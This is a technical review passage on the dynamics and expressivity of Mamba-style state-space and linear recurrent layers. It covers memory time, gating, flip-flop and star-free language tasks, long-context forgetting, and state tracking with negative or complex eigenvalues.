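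Zucchet and Orvieto's theory does not strictly cover Mamba, because Δ varies with the input, but they expect similar behaviour because the transition is diagonal. An experiment with GRUs, whose gates also vary with the input, gives some support. In next-token prediction with untrained four-block networks, lengthening the memory made gradients explode in plain diagonal recurrences but not in GRUs.

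They also trained linear networks to imitate other linear networks with long memories. A diagonal design with both remedies clearly outperformed a fully connected one with ten times as many parameters. Restricting the full matrix to small blocks on its diagonal was enough to close most of the gap. At the optimum, the loss was about equally steep in the diagonal and fully connected networks. But in the diagonal networks, the steep directions lined up with a few individual parameters, so the optimiser Adam could take small steps in those and larger steps in the rest.

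With either remedy, sensitivity to the angle of a complex eigenvalue still explodes as the modulus approaches 1. Zucchet and Orvieto suggest this may be why designers of models such as Mamba-1 saw no benefit from complex numbers. Mamba-3 uses rotations again. If the analysis carries over to it, its angles should be hardest to train in the heads that forget most slowly.

### When the input keeps changing

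When the input changes over time, an attracting path replaces the fixed point, and a bifurcation changes the number or stability of such paths. Kim and O (2013) define these bifurcations for a single quantity x that follows a time-varying equation, in *Conditions for Bifurcations in a Non-Autonomous Scalar Differential Equations*. In their pitchfork bifurcation, the path x = 0 is pullback attracting when the parameter μ is zero or negative. When μ is positive, that path is unstable and two others attract nearby states, one above zero and one below. Both approach zero as μ does.

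Ju and Qi (2020), in *An Invariant Set Bifurcation Theory for Nonautonomous Nonlinear Evolution Equations*, prove more generally that a new invariant set splits off from zero as a parameter crosses an eigenvalue. They assume a nonlinear term that pulls states back towards zero. Without that term, states grow without limit once the parameter has crossed the eigenvalue, and no new set forms.

An affine layer lacks such a term. Suppose a text alternates between two tokens, one with multiplier 0.5 and one with multiplier m. Each pair of tokens multiplies the gap between two trajectories by m/2, so the Lyapunov exponent is ½ log(m/2) and changes sign at m = 2. As m rises past 2, the layer loses its only attracting path and no new one appears.

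In Mamba, the exponent stays strictly negative when inputs are bounded. Switching the input from prose to computer code may therefore make a channel forget faster or slower, but it cannot change the exponent's sign.

### Memory time and sequence length

A gradual change in memory time can produce a sudden change in test accuracy. After T tokens, a channel with memory time τ = 1/(Δ|A|) keeps a fraction exp(−T/τ) of a stored value. At T = 1,000, it keeps 0.005% of the value if τ = 100, 37% if τ = 1,000, and 90% if τ = 10,000. If a readout is correct only when at least half the value remains, its accuracy may jump from chance to near perfect as training lengthens τ.

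The channel itself has only passed through a smooth crossover. Its memory time must grow about 22-fold for the channel to go from keeping 10% of the value to keeping 90%, and this factor is the same at every T. Testing on longer texts therefore shifts the crossover to longer memory times without making it sharper.

### Abrupt changes in what a layer learns

Gradient descent is itself a dynamical system, whose state is the set of weights. It can have attractors and bifurcations even if the layer it trains is linear in its hidden state.

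Smékal and colleagues solve a simple case. They hold the transition fixed and train only the write and read weights of a one-dimensional layer. If the two weights start equal, their product Λ follows

dΛ/ds = 2Λ(p − qΛ),

where s is training time, p measures how strongly the filtered input correlates with the target, and q measures the strength of the filtered input. Starting small, Λ stays low for a while, rises quickly and levels off at p/q. The rise may look like a transition, but the training equation has the same two fixed points throughout, an unstable one at zero and a stable one at p/q.

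Training the transition as well makes learning more abrupt. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) train a linear network to add up random input while forgetting it at a rate c*. If the weights start small, the read-in and readout weights first align with each other. One eigenvalue then separates from the rest and brings the network's forgetting rate c towards c*. The loss falls very sharply in this phase because its formula contains terms like 1/c.

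A simplified version, with the other weights fixed and c* close to zero, gives c = (c₀³ − 4.5s)^(1/3), where c₀ is the starting rate. If c₀ = 1, the memory time 1/c is 2.2 at s = 0.2 and 4.6 at s = 0.22, and it becomes infinite at s = 0.222. The curve has a break only in the limit c* = 0. For any positive c*, the change is fast but smooth, and the layer's state keeps its one attractor throughout.

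In *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025) found a true transition by varying the task. In one experiment, the target depends on the first and last of T inputs and on none in between. A network with a single recurrent weight r can't carry the first input forward without also carrying the irrelevant ones, so the learned r is a compromise. As the first input becomes more important, r stays near zero and then jumps. The jump gets sharper as T increases, unlike the crossover in memory time.

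Proca and colleagues prove that the transition is first-order for T > 3, meaning that the best r changes discontinuously. When r is small, carrying the first input lowers the loss by an amount that scales as r^(T−1), while carrying the others raises it by an amount that scales as r². For T > 3 the increase is larger near zero, so r = 0 remains a local minimum, and a better solution can appear only some distance from zero.

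Their network allows r to exceed 1, but a similar jump occurs if r must stay between 0 and 1, as in Mamba. For T = 10, r = 0 gives the lowest loss until the first input's correlation with the target is √10 − 1 (about 2.16) times the last input's. Beyond that, the best r is as close to 1 as possible. The trained network goes from having no memory to having nearly permanent memory, but its state has one attracting fixed point both before and after the jump.

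Noise can also cause a bifurcation in learning. In *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) add internal noise to almost the same task that Bordelon and colleagues studied. With a penalty on large weights, enough noise makes it best for the network to learn nothing. In their equations for small weights, with a leak rate of 1, a target forgetting rate of 1 and a penalty of 0.1, the weights grow if the noise strength in the least noisy direction is below 4.8 and shrink to zero if it is above. Zero weights thus change from an unstable fixed point of training to a stable one.

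These studies use fixed transitions, so they do not directly describe Mamba. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified Mamba block with the input-dependent transition 1 − σ(w·x), where w is a trained gating vector. Training starts from w = 0, so every token has a transition of 0.5. In one of their tasks, the label depends on which of two kinds of token occur close together. Gradient descent on this task pushes w away from the irrelevant tokens, so their transitions rise towards 1. For example, an irrelevant token with w·x = −3 has a transition of 0.95. The block learns to hold its state through these tokens, and every transition stays between 0 and 1.

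### Important changes that are not bifurcations

Pascanu and colleagues describe a bifurcation as a point where the long-run behaviour stops being topologically equivalent to what it was before. Two maps F and G are topologically equivalent if some continuous relabelling φ of the states, with a continuous inverse, satisfies φ(F(h)) = G(φ(h)) for every state h. The relabelling can stretch or bend the state space but not tear it.

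This equivalence is loose. Squaring h while keeping its sign turns h → 0.5h into h → 0.25h, and other powers connect any two multipliers strictly between 0 and 1. Multipliers of 0.5 and 0.999 are therefore equivalent, although a layer with the first loses half of a stored value in one step and a layer with the second takes 693 steps to do so.

Straight decay and spiral decay are equivalent too. Suppose one map multiplies a pair of numbers by 0.9, and another does the same but also rotates the pair by an angle θ. Rotating each state h by θ log|h|/log 0.9 converts the first map into the second. This conversion twists the plane more and more tightly towards the centre but is still continuous. A pair of eigenvalues can therefore change from real to complex without a bifurcation, as long as both moduli stay below 1. The difference can still be decisive for computation, since Mamba-3 solved parity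 only with its input-dependent rotation.

A sign change in a single real multiplier is a less clear-cut case. As a goes from 0.5 to −0.5, the update h → ah + b passes through a = 0, where it sends every state to b in one step. The maps for positive and negative a are not topologically equivalent, because a negative a moves states to the opposite side of the fixed point. But the fixed point b/(1 − a) attracts every state throughout, so the long-run behaviour does not change. The sign still determines whether a real-valued layer can compute parity at every length.

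Mamba-3 can reach a negative multiplier without passing through zero. It scales a pair of state numbers by α and rotates them, and a half turn multiplies both by −α. The transition has modulus α at every angle in between, so it never erases the state.

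## Storing a value by gating: holding, writing and forgetting

An affine layer can store a value by hardly changing it from one token to the next. It has at most one attractor, so it cannot store a value by settling into one of several. In a Mamba channel, the current input determines whether the state keeps its old value, takes on a new one or ends up between the two.

### The gate inside the Mamba update

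Take a channel with one state number, A = −1 and B = 1. Let z be the number inside the softplus, so that Δ = log(1 + e^z). The transition is then

exp(−Δ) = 1/(1 + e^z) = 1 − σ(z),

where σ is the sigmoid. Under the exact zero-order hold, the write coefficient is (exp(ΔA) − 1)/A = 1 − exp(−Δ) = σ(z). Writing g for σ(z) and x for the channel's input gives

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t.

The gate g sets the weights in an average of the old state and the input.

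| z | Δ | Old value kept | Weight on x, exact rule | Weight on x, released code | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.0009 | 99.9% | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | hold |
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | blend |
| 5 | 5.01 | 0.7% | 0.993 | 5.01 | overwrite |

With a learned B_t, the input x_t in this formula becomes B_t u_t, so a layer can combine forgetting and writing in other ways. If B_t is zero, a token with a large g clears the state and writes nothing. A layer can also add new items while keeping most of the old state. For example, if g is 0.01 and B_t u_t is 100, the token adds 1 to the state and keeps 99% of the old value.

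### The flip-flop task

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, designed a task that requires only holding and overwriting a bit. A flip-flop string alternates between instructions, which are w (write), i (ignore) and r (read), and bits. The bit after each r must equal the bit after the most recent w. For example, w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0 is valid, but w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0 is not.

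The models trained on strings in which about 80% of the instructions were i, then were tested on strings with about 98% or 10%. A one-layer LSTM answered every read correctly in all 100 training runs. Transformers made occasional errors on both kinds of test string, although they had 20 times as many training samples as the LSTM.

Sarrof and colleagues show how two gated layers can solve the task at any length. The first layer stores the latest instruction. Its transition is 0 on w, i and r, so each instruction replaces the previous one. On bits, its transition is 1 and it writes nothing, so it keeps the stored instruction. It also passes on the current token, so when a bit arrives, the second layer receives both the bit and the instruction before it. If that instruction was w, the second layer's transition is 0 and it writes the bit. Otherwise, its transition is 1 and it writes nothing.

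| Token | First layer holds | Second layer's transition | Second layer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | 1 | nothing yet |
| 1 | w | 0 | 1 |
| i | i | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | i | 1 | 1 |
| w | w | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | w | 0 | 0 |
| r | r | 1 | 0 |

After the r, the second layer holds 0, so the next bit must be 0. An affine update is enough because the second layer's gate depends on the last two tokens, not on the stored bit.

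Sarrof and colleagues trained a one-layer Mamba that reached zero errors after about 1,400 steps, including on strings with unusually long gaps between writes and reads. They suggest that one layer was enough because Mamba's short convolution already gives the layer access to the previous token.

### Star-free languages

The flip-flop is a building block for a much larger class of tasks, recognizing the star-free regular languages. A regular language is star-free if some expression defines it without the star operator, which stands for any number of repetitions. The expression may use only the empty set, the empty string, single symbols, concatenation, union, intersection and complement. Parity, for example, is not star-free. The language (01)*, which contains 01 repeated any number of times, is star-free despite its usual notation, because it consists of the empty string and every bit string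 that starts with 0, ends with 1 and contains neither 00 nor 11.

Sarrof and colleagues prove that, among regular languages, stacks of layers with nonnegative transitions can model exactly the star-free ones at finite precision. Star-free languages are the regular languages that don't require counting modulo a number. Modeling a language here means outputting, after any valid prefix, the set of symbols that can come next.

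The positive half of the proof uses classical theorems by Krohn and Rhodes and by Schützenberger, which together imply that a chain of set-reset automata can recognise any star-free language. In a set-reset automaton, each symbol either leaves the state alone or sets it to a value that depends only on that symbol. A gated layer does this with a transition of 1 to keep the state and 0 to replace it. Each automaton in the chain reads the input and the previous states of the automata below it, so a stack of layers can reproduce the chain.

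However, the chain requires the previous output of the layer below, and a layer receives the current one. Sarrof and colleagues insert an extra layer with a transition of 1/4 to recover the previous output. If the previous symbol was a 1, it contributes 1/4 to the state, while all earlier symbols together contribute at most 1/12, so a readout of limited precision can distinguish the two. With a transition of 1/2, the earlier symbols could contribute almost as much as the previous one.

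For languages that are not star-free, the argument that rules out parity applies.

Sarrof and colleagues found that Mamba learned all 11 star-free languages they tried. After training on strings of up to 50 symbols, the best models scored 100% on lengths 51 to 100 for ten of the languages and 99.85% for the other. Mamba did worse on longer strings from languages that need an unlimited counter. On balanced brackets, a one-layer Mamba scored 100% up to length 50, 62.6% on lengths 51 to 100 and 13.9% on lengths 101 to 150. They suggest this is because the size of the state stays bounded when a layer only holds and overwrites values, but grows with string length when it counts.

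### How long a hold lasts

The construction uses transitions of exactly 0 and 1, which Mamba can only approach, so every token erases a little. If Δ stays constant, half the stored value is gone after

ln 2/(|A|Δ)

tokens, which is 693 when |A|Δ = 0.001.

Strictly speaking, the positive half of the theorem therefore does not cover Mamba. If a text repeats i 0 forever after a write, the state converges to the same periodic orbit whichever bit the layer stored, and a readout of limited precision eventually cannot recover the bit. But Mamba can come very close to holding a value exactly. With |A| = 1, keeping 90% of a value requires z to be below about −9.2 for 1,000 tokens and below about −16.1 for a million.

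Writes from filler tokens can do more harm to a stored value than decay does. Suppose the state holds +1, and every filler token has g = 0.001 and x = −1. After t tokens the state is 2(0.999)^t − 1, which turns negative at the 693rd token. If each x were +1 or −1 at random, the writes would mostly cancel, and the state at that point would still be within a few hundredths of 0.5. A layer can avoid the problem by setting B_t to exactly zero on filler tokens, which it can't do with Δ.

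Rounding makes a hold exact in 32-bit arithmetic when Δ is tiny, and storing the state in a coarser format has the same effect at much larger step sizes. In bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, the largest number below 1 is about 0.996. If a program rounded the state to this format after every token, a state of 1 with |A|Δ = 0.001 would fall to 0.999 and round back to 1 each time. Rounding would cancel any loss below about 0.2% per token, but it would also cancel equally small writes.

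### Why a held value is not an attractor

During a perfect hold, the update is h → h, so every state is a fixed point. None of these fixed points is attracting, because a state displaced by 0.01 stays displaced by 0.01. Every direction in the state space is therefore neutral.

An imperfect hold, such as h → 0.999h + 0.001x, has its attractor at the filler's value x, not at the stored value, so the state drifts toward x and the memory is gradually lost. An overwrite is the same attraction at full strength, taking every state to x in one step. A gated layer therefore writes by attracting the state strongly for one token and holds by making the attraction very weak.

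The tanh unit with w = 2 can keep only two values, so a state left at 0.37 would drift up to 0.957. A gated layer can hold any number, including 0.37. But the tanh unit recovers from a weak pulse, while a single token with a large step size erases whatever a gated channel holds. Whether the channel keeps its value depends entirely on the step sizes that the layer computes for later tokens.

### When the step size cannot stay near zero

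*Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) analyses layers that fail to "freeze time", meaning that they cannot keep Δ near zero over a long span. If the step sizes over every relevant span of n tokens add up to at least cn, the fraction of a stored value that survives n tokens is at most exp(−|A|cn), so influence decays exponentially with distance. With |A| = 1, at most 0.005% of a value survives 1,000 tokens when c = 0.01, but up to 37% can survive when c = 0.001. Horbatko proves the same kind of bound for the effect of an earlier token on the block's later output, provided that each token's coefficients depend only on that token.

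With bounded inputs, every Mamba layer has a minimum step size, so the condition always holds for some c. In practice, the important quantity is the size of c relative to one over the distance.

Horbatko expects Mamba to fail in this way when relevant and irrelevant tokens have similar representations, because the layer then cannot give them different step sizes. *Sessa* proposes putting attention inside the recurrent loop, which under certain assumptions makes a token's influence decay as a power of distance instead of exponentially.

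### How trained models choose what to store

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found in *Beyond State Capacity* that two large trained Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, had trouble telling relevant tokens from irrelevant ones in time to store the relevant ones. Each prompt named a person, listed a phonebook and then asked for that person's ten-digit number. Since the name came first, the model needed to store only one entry, yet accuracy fell as the phonebook grew. Marking the right entry with an extra word more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

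They then reran the unmarked prompts, replacing the step sizes at the ten digits of the right number with those from the marked prompts. Accuracy rose almost to the marked level, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unmarked level. Multiplying the step sizes at those ten digits by a large enough constant made accuracy nearly perfect. None of these interventions directly changed the step sizes at later entries, so the state could evidently hold the number once the layers had written it strongly enough.

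The layers wrote the requested entry too weakly because information about which tokens belonged to it arrived late. Yarden and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect this information in each layer's activations. In unmarked prompts, it became clear in the token representations only after nearly ten layers, and in the step sizes several layers later. The layers where better step sizes improved accuracy were in the early and middle parts of the network. In some of these layers, the token representations already contained the information, but the step sizes did not yet reflect it.

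Storage also varies by channel and by type of token. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) identifies a sparse set of channels whose transitions preserve early input. Intervening on them reduced recall of the first item in a sequence, and the effect grew with sequence length. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) reports that networks trained to reconstruct text from Mamba's hidden states lost substantially more information about mathematical tokens, names of organisations and non-standard dialects of English than about other text.

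### Restoring an overwritten value

Overwriting destroys the old value, so a task that needs that value back requires holding several numbers. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (Zhou, 2026) adds an instruction that cancels the latest remaining write. After writes of 1, 0 and 1, for example, one undo restores the 0 and a second restores the first 1. A gated layer could keep a separate register for each write, with another layer tracking how many writes are active. Sarrof and colleagues use a similar construction for nested brackets of limited depth.

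Zhou trained small Mamba-2 models on strings of up to 50 tokens. The table shows the percentage of strings on which the models answered every read correctly.

| Model | Plain task, up to 50 | Plain task, 51–100 | With undo, up to 50 | With undo, 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 100 | 96.25 | 95.95 | 79.10 |
| Two layers | 100 | 99.05 | 98.55 | 87.35 |

The two-layer model scored 41.1% on a harder test of eleven writes followed by ten undos, still within 50 tokens. Zhou concludes that it had learned to flip the current bit at each undo, which gives the right answer whenever the last two writes differ. Zhou tested the 552 strings it answered correctly, attributed 38% to this shortcut, and found lost history in only 2%. Zhou infers that the model stores the old values but fails to retrieve them.

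The evidence for that inference is weak. If the written bits were random, ten flips would return the last bit written, which matches the first bit half the time, so flipping alone would score about 50%, not 41%. The 2% figure comes only from strings with correct answers, where the old value was most likely to have survived. Zhou also acknowledges that Mamba-2's shared decay might make the correct solution impossible. All the numbers in a head decay together, so a layer can overwrite one register while holding another only if the two are in different heads.

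### Holding too much

Models can also fail because they forget too little. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether Mamba-2 models trained on 8K-token texts could find a five-digit passkey in a long text. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect within 8K tokens, but they did poorly or failed completely beyond 16K, even when the passkey was near the end. A model that only forgot old text would still have found the recent passkeys.

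In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8K tokens. At that rate, they would take more than 1.8 million tokens to lose half of it.

A Mamba-2 head stores each item along a direction B_t and retrieves it with a matching C_t. The directions have 128 components, so at most 128 can be mutually perpendicular. If a head stores more than 128 items, they overlap, and each old item that has not faded adds an error to the readout.

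Chen and colleagues supported this explanation by making the models forget without retraining them. One method multiplied every B_t by 0.75 and every transition by 0.9999, which alone halves a value within about 6,900 tokens. The other took the state from r tokens earlier, multiplied it by all the transitions since, and subtracted the result from the current state. Because the update is affine, this left only the writes of the last r tokens. Both methods reduced the loss on long texts, but the first made predictions on short texts worse.

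The attracting path matters little in practice for heads that forget this slowly, because a training text ends long before the state gets near it. If one token repeats and the state starts at zero, a head that loses 0.3% of a value in 8K tokens also covers only 0.3% of the distance to its fixed point in that time. On longer texts, the state can keep moving into a range that never occurred in training.

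Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, argue that these unfamiliar states cause the failure. In a Mamba-2 model trained on 2K-token texts, the spread of the state's values nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. To test this, they briefly trained existing models further, starting each text from a nonzero state. Random noise helped little. Noise with the same mean and variance as real final states helped the 370- and 780-million-parameter models but not the 1.3-billion one. Using the final state of a different text removed the failure in all the models on texts of up to 32K tokens after 100 training steps. With 500 steps, models trained on 2K-token texts could handle 128K.

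After this extra training, the state was larger than before at almost every position, but its distribution no longer changed much past the training length, so large states were not the problem in themselves. The predictions also depended less on the distant beginning of the text.

Chen and colleagues found that Mamba-2 learns to forget only if its training texts exceed a certain length, which grows linearly with the size of the state. The success of Buitrago Ruiz and Gu with 2K-token texts suggests that long training texts matter mainly because they expose the model to the states that long texts produce. After fine-tuning on 2K-token texts that started from matched noise, the 780-million-parameter model could still hold information for a long time, retrieving passkeys perfectly from 256K-token texts.

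## Storing a state with eigenvalues of modulus one

A gated channel holds a value by changing it as little as possible. To compute parity, however, a layer has to move its state from one value to another at every 1 in the input, without shrinking the difference between the values. A transition can do this if its eigenvalues have modulus one. Apart from 1 itself, these eigenvalues are −1, which flips the sign of a number, and complex pairs, which rotate two numbers through an angle.

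### Parity with a negative multiplier

Grazzi and colleagues give a recurrence on a single number that computes parity exactly:

input 0: h → h, and input 1: h → −h + 1.

If the state starts at 0, the string 1011 takes it through 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the final 1 means that the number of ones is odd. The state is always 0 or 1, so unlike a counter, it needs no extra digits as the string grows.

On the string 111…, this state alternates between 0 and 1. The tanh unit with w = −2 also alternates, but its cycle is a limit cycle, which nearby states approach. Nearby states do not approach the affine cycle, because reading 11 returns every state exactly to where it was. Every number h except ½ therefore lies on its own two-step cycle, between h and 1 − h, and these cycles form a continuous family. If noise moves the state from 0 to 0.1, it alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 from then on. A readout with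 its threshold at ½ still gives the right answer, but the error stays, and later errors add to it.

### Counting modulo 3 with a rotation

Counting ones modulo 3 takes three states that follow one another in a circle. With two numbers, a layer can get them by rotating the state by 120° at every 1 and leaving it alone at every 0. The rotation is

R = [[−1/2, −√3/2], [√3/2, −1/2]].

A rotation by 120° takes (1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.87), then to (−0.5, −0.87), then back to (1, 0). Its eigenvalues are the complex pair −1/2 ± i√3/2, which have modulus one. The orbits form a continuous family. A state disturbed to (1.1, 0) keeps circling at radius 1.1, and a state pushed 10° ahead stays 10° ahead.

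Real multipliers, even negative ones, cannot replace the rotation. On a string of ones, a layer with real eigenvalues eventually alternates between at most two states after rounding. If the transitions are diagonal or triangular, the next layer receives an input that repeats every two steps, so its state can repeat every four steps, and so on up the stack. All these periods are powers of two, so no layer can count modulo 3. Grazzi and colleagues prove that counting modulo any number that is not a power of two requires some product of transitions to have a non-real eigenvalue. A product of real triangular matrices is also real and triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are all real.

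A product of non-triangular matrices can be a rotation even when each matrix has only real eigenvalues. With β = 2 and a key of length one, DeltaNet's transition I − βkkᵀ is a reflection, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Two reflections in mirror lines 60° apart combine to rotate the plane by 120°.

Using a complex number is more direct, because multiplying it by e^(iθ) rotates it by θ. *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (Karuvally, Keller and colleagues, 2025) introduces the AUSSM, a diagonal layer in which every multiplier has this form and θ depends on the input. To count the 1s in the input modulo k, the layer rotates its state by 360°/k at each 1.

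### Widening the range of eigenvalues

Grazzi and colleagues made small changes to existing layers to allow negative eigenvalues. In Mamba, they replaced each multiplier s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1. In DeltaNet, they doubled β. Both changes widen the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] without extra computation, and no transition can increase the state's norm.

The models were trained on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 40 to 256. In the table, a score of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, and each score is the best of three runs. The sLSTM is a nonlinear recurrent network.

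| Model and range | Parity | Modular arithmetic, no brackets | Modular arithmetic, brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, [0, 1] | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, [0, 1] | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |
| sLSTM | 1.000 | 0.787 | 0.178 |

Both layers learned parity, but only DeltaNet came close to solving arithmetic without brackets. This fits the theory, because the widened Mamba still has a real diagonal transition matrix, while DeltaNet can combine reflections into rotations.

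The multiplier in widened Mamba, 2s − 1, can only approach −1, because s = exp(−Δ|A|) never reaches zero. With Δ|A| = 5 the multiplier is −0.987, and the gap between the two parity states halves after about 50 ones in the input. With Δ|A| = 10 the gap halves after about 7,600 ones. Holding a state is also harder than with a multiplier of s, because 2s − 1 is twice as far from 1 as s is.

A reflection can also swap two entries of the state, which makes DeltaNet suitable for tracking rearrangements. In another experiment, models trained on sequences of 32 moves had to track the order of five objects. When each move swapped at most two objects, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, while the original DeltaNet, with five layers, generalised only slightly beyond the training length. All the models did worse when moves rearranged three objects at once, and Mamba did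 poorly throughout.

Multiplying several DeltaNet-type matrices at each token removes this restriction. Grazzi and colleagues prove that if every symbol permutes an automaton's states and moves at most k of them, one layer with products of k − 1 reflections can track the state. With enough layers and enough factors in each product, a model can recognise any regular language. Some automata also have symbols that send several states to the same state. For these symbols the layer needs a transition matrix of zero, which can be written as a product of projections. The proof allows the number of layers to grow exponentially with the number of states, so it doesn't show that the construction is practical.

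The wider eigenvalue range did not destabilise language-model training. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and a 370-million-parameter Mamba model on 100 billion tokens, without changing the learning rate. Validation perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was slightly worse than with the original range. DeltaNet improved on code and mathematics, where the researchers had expected state tracking to help.

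### Why the sign has to depend on the input

A multiplier of −1 that is the same for every token flips the state at each 0 as well as at each 1, so it tracks the length of the string instead of its parity. Khavari and colleagues' proof for diagonal stacks shows that adding Mamba layers to such a layer does not help. They trained a two-layer combination of S4D and Mamba, which did no better than chance on longer strings, just like Mamba alone. They leave open the case of non-diagonal layers.

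### What diagonal layers cannot track

Even with input-dependent rotation angles, a diagonal layer cannot register the order of its inputs, which matters in many tasks. Suppose three cups stand in a row. Swapping the first two and then moving every cup one place along, with the last going to the front, gives a different result from doing the same moves in the opposite order. Mathematicians call a set of reversible moves like these a group, and the group is Abelian if order never matters. The six rearrangements of three cups form a non-Abelian group, unlike addition modulo 3, which is Abelian.

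Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a single diagonal layer, even with complex multipliers, can track a finite group at every length in finite precision only if the group is Abelian. Their proof first rules out storing the state in coordinates that shrink. Suppose the group describes shuffles of a row of cups, and move x shrinks some coordinate. Repeating x enough times rounds that coordinate to the fixed point of x, whatever its earlier value, and the number of repetitions can be chosen so that the cups return to their original order. The coordinate has then lost any information about that order, so a correct readout cannot depend on it. Coordinates that grow or drift are similarly useless because they overflow.

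Only rotations remain, and in each coordinate they must all have the same centre. Otherwise, some sequence of updates would make the state grow without limit. For example, h → −h rotates the state about 0, and h → −h + 1 rotates it about ½. Applying the first and then the second gives h → h + 1, and repeating this pair eventually makes the state overflow. Rotations about a common centre give the same result in any order, so the layer cannot track a group in which order matters.

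A second layer can solve the cup problem by using the state of the first. The first layer holds +1 or −1 and changes sign at every swap. The second holds one of three angles and rotates by 120° when the cups move along, in a direction set by the first layer's sign. The result therefore depends on the order of swaps and moves. In general, k diagonal layers can track a group exactly when it breaks down into a chain of k Abelian parts. The 60 even rearrangements of five objects have no such chain, so no number of diagonal layers can track them. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) notes that the depth needed grows with an automaton's algebraic complexity, even for automata that diagonal stacks can track.

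Training often fails to find solutions that exist. Shakerinava and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 moves and recorded the longest sequence, up to 1,000, on which accuracy stayed above 90%. A one-layer AUSSM reached 1,000 on parity and 940 on addition modulo 6, but only 240 on addition modulo 60. On the three-cup problem, the two-layer version did not generalise at all, while an ordinary nonlinear network reached 1,000. When they started the AUSSM close to the known solution, it learned the task and generalised to at least four times the training length, so the difficulty in this case was in training rather than in what the layer could represent.

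### A layer that never forgets

Modulus one is a disadvantage when a layer reads ordinary text, most of which it should forget. In the AUSSM, every past write stays in the state at full size. If each write is random with variance 1, a state entry typically has size √T after T tokens, or 100 after 10,000 tokens, and each write is a small part of the total. With a multiplier of 0.999, the typical size levels off at about 22. The AUSSM also cannot solve the flip-flop task from the previous section, because an overwrite must send different old states to the same new one, which a rotation cannot do.

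Karuvally and colleagues tested the AUSSM, Mamba and a hybrid that alternates layers of the two. They trained the models on sequences of length up to 40 and tested them on lengths up to 256. A score of 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Mamba | AUSSM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.13 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Modular arithmetic, no brackets | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Repetition | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
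| Majority count | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

Karuvally and colleagues suggest that tasks like the last may need decay. The hybrid combined most of the strengths of both. They also prove that such stacks can recognise every regular language whose groups all break down into Abelian parts, if precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

Mamba-3's transition α_t R_t combines a decay α_t with a rotation R_t, and both the decay and the rotation angle depend on the input. A token can therefore rotate the state with almost no loss, hold it, or erase it.

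Because α_t < 1, the stored state still fades, but fading alone does not change its angle. Suppose nothing new enters a pair and α is 0.99 at every step. After 224 tokens the pair has only about a tenth of its original length, but its direction still gives the count. A normalisation after the layer can restore the length, and a 32-bit number stays large enough to store at full precision for about 8,700 tokens. The practical danger is that other writes to the same pair swamp what is left. Keeping α_t close to 1 on the relevant tokens reduces that danger.

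### Testing rotation in Mamba-3

Liang and Song compare each pair of state numbers in Mamba-3 to a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. An underdamped oscillator swings back and forth as it comes to rest. An overdamped one returns without swinging, and a critically damped one lies on the boundary between the two. Liang and Song built all three as versions of one layer, with the same state size, step size and rule for writing to the state. The layer's continuous-time eigenvalues are −a ± √κ, where a sets the decay. A negative κ makes them complex, which gives the underdamped case and matches Mamba-3's rotation.

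During training, the maximum string length rose from 40 to 160. Liang and Song tried eight learning rates for each model, chose the best setting on validation data and tested at length 224. They used one layer for parity and counting modulo 3, and three layers for modular arithmetic. Scores are percentages, where 0 means chance performance.

| Variant | Eigenvalues of the transition | Parity | Modulo 3 | Arithmetic, no brackets |
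|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | positive | 3.91 | 0.04 | 36.76 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | positive | 3.03 | 0.78 | 48.95 |
| Mamba-3 with fixed rotation | complex, same angle for every token | 4.05 | 0.85 | 25.49 |
| Overdamped | two different positive values | 3.27 | 0.58 | 81.60 |
| Critically damped | one repeated positive value | 3.22 | 0.32 | 1.97 |
| Underdamped (Mamba-3) | complex, angle set by the input | 100.0 | 95.26 | 95.68 |

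The algebra rules out an exact solution to parity and counting modulo 3 for the variants with positive eigenvalues. The experiment shows that these variants also fail at moderate lengths, and that training finds the solution when the layer can express it. The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. The overdamped layer scored 81.60% with no oscillation, while the critically damped layer, which is between the overdamped and underdamped cases, scored 1.97%. Differences in how easily the variants train probably explain part of this gap.

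The learned angles nearly match those in the hand construction. In one pair of state numbers from the parity model, an input of 0 rotated the state by 0.50° and an input of 1 rotated it by 179.51°. In a pair from the modulo-3 model, the angles were 0.21° and 119.78°. Liang and Song selected these pairs, so other pairs may behave differently.

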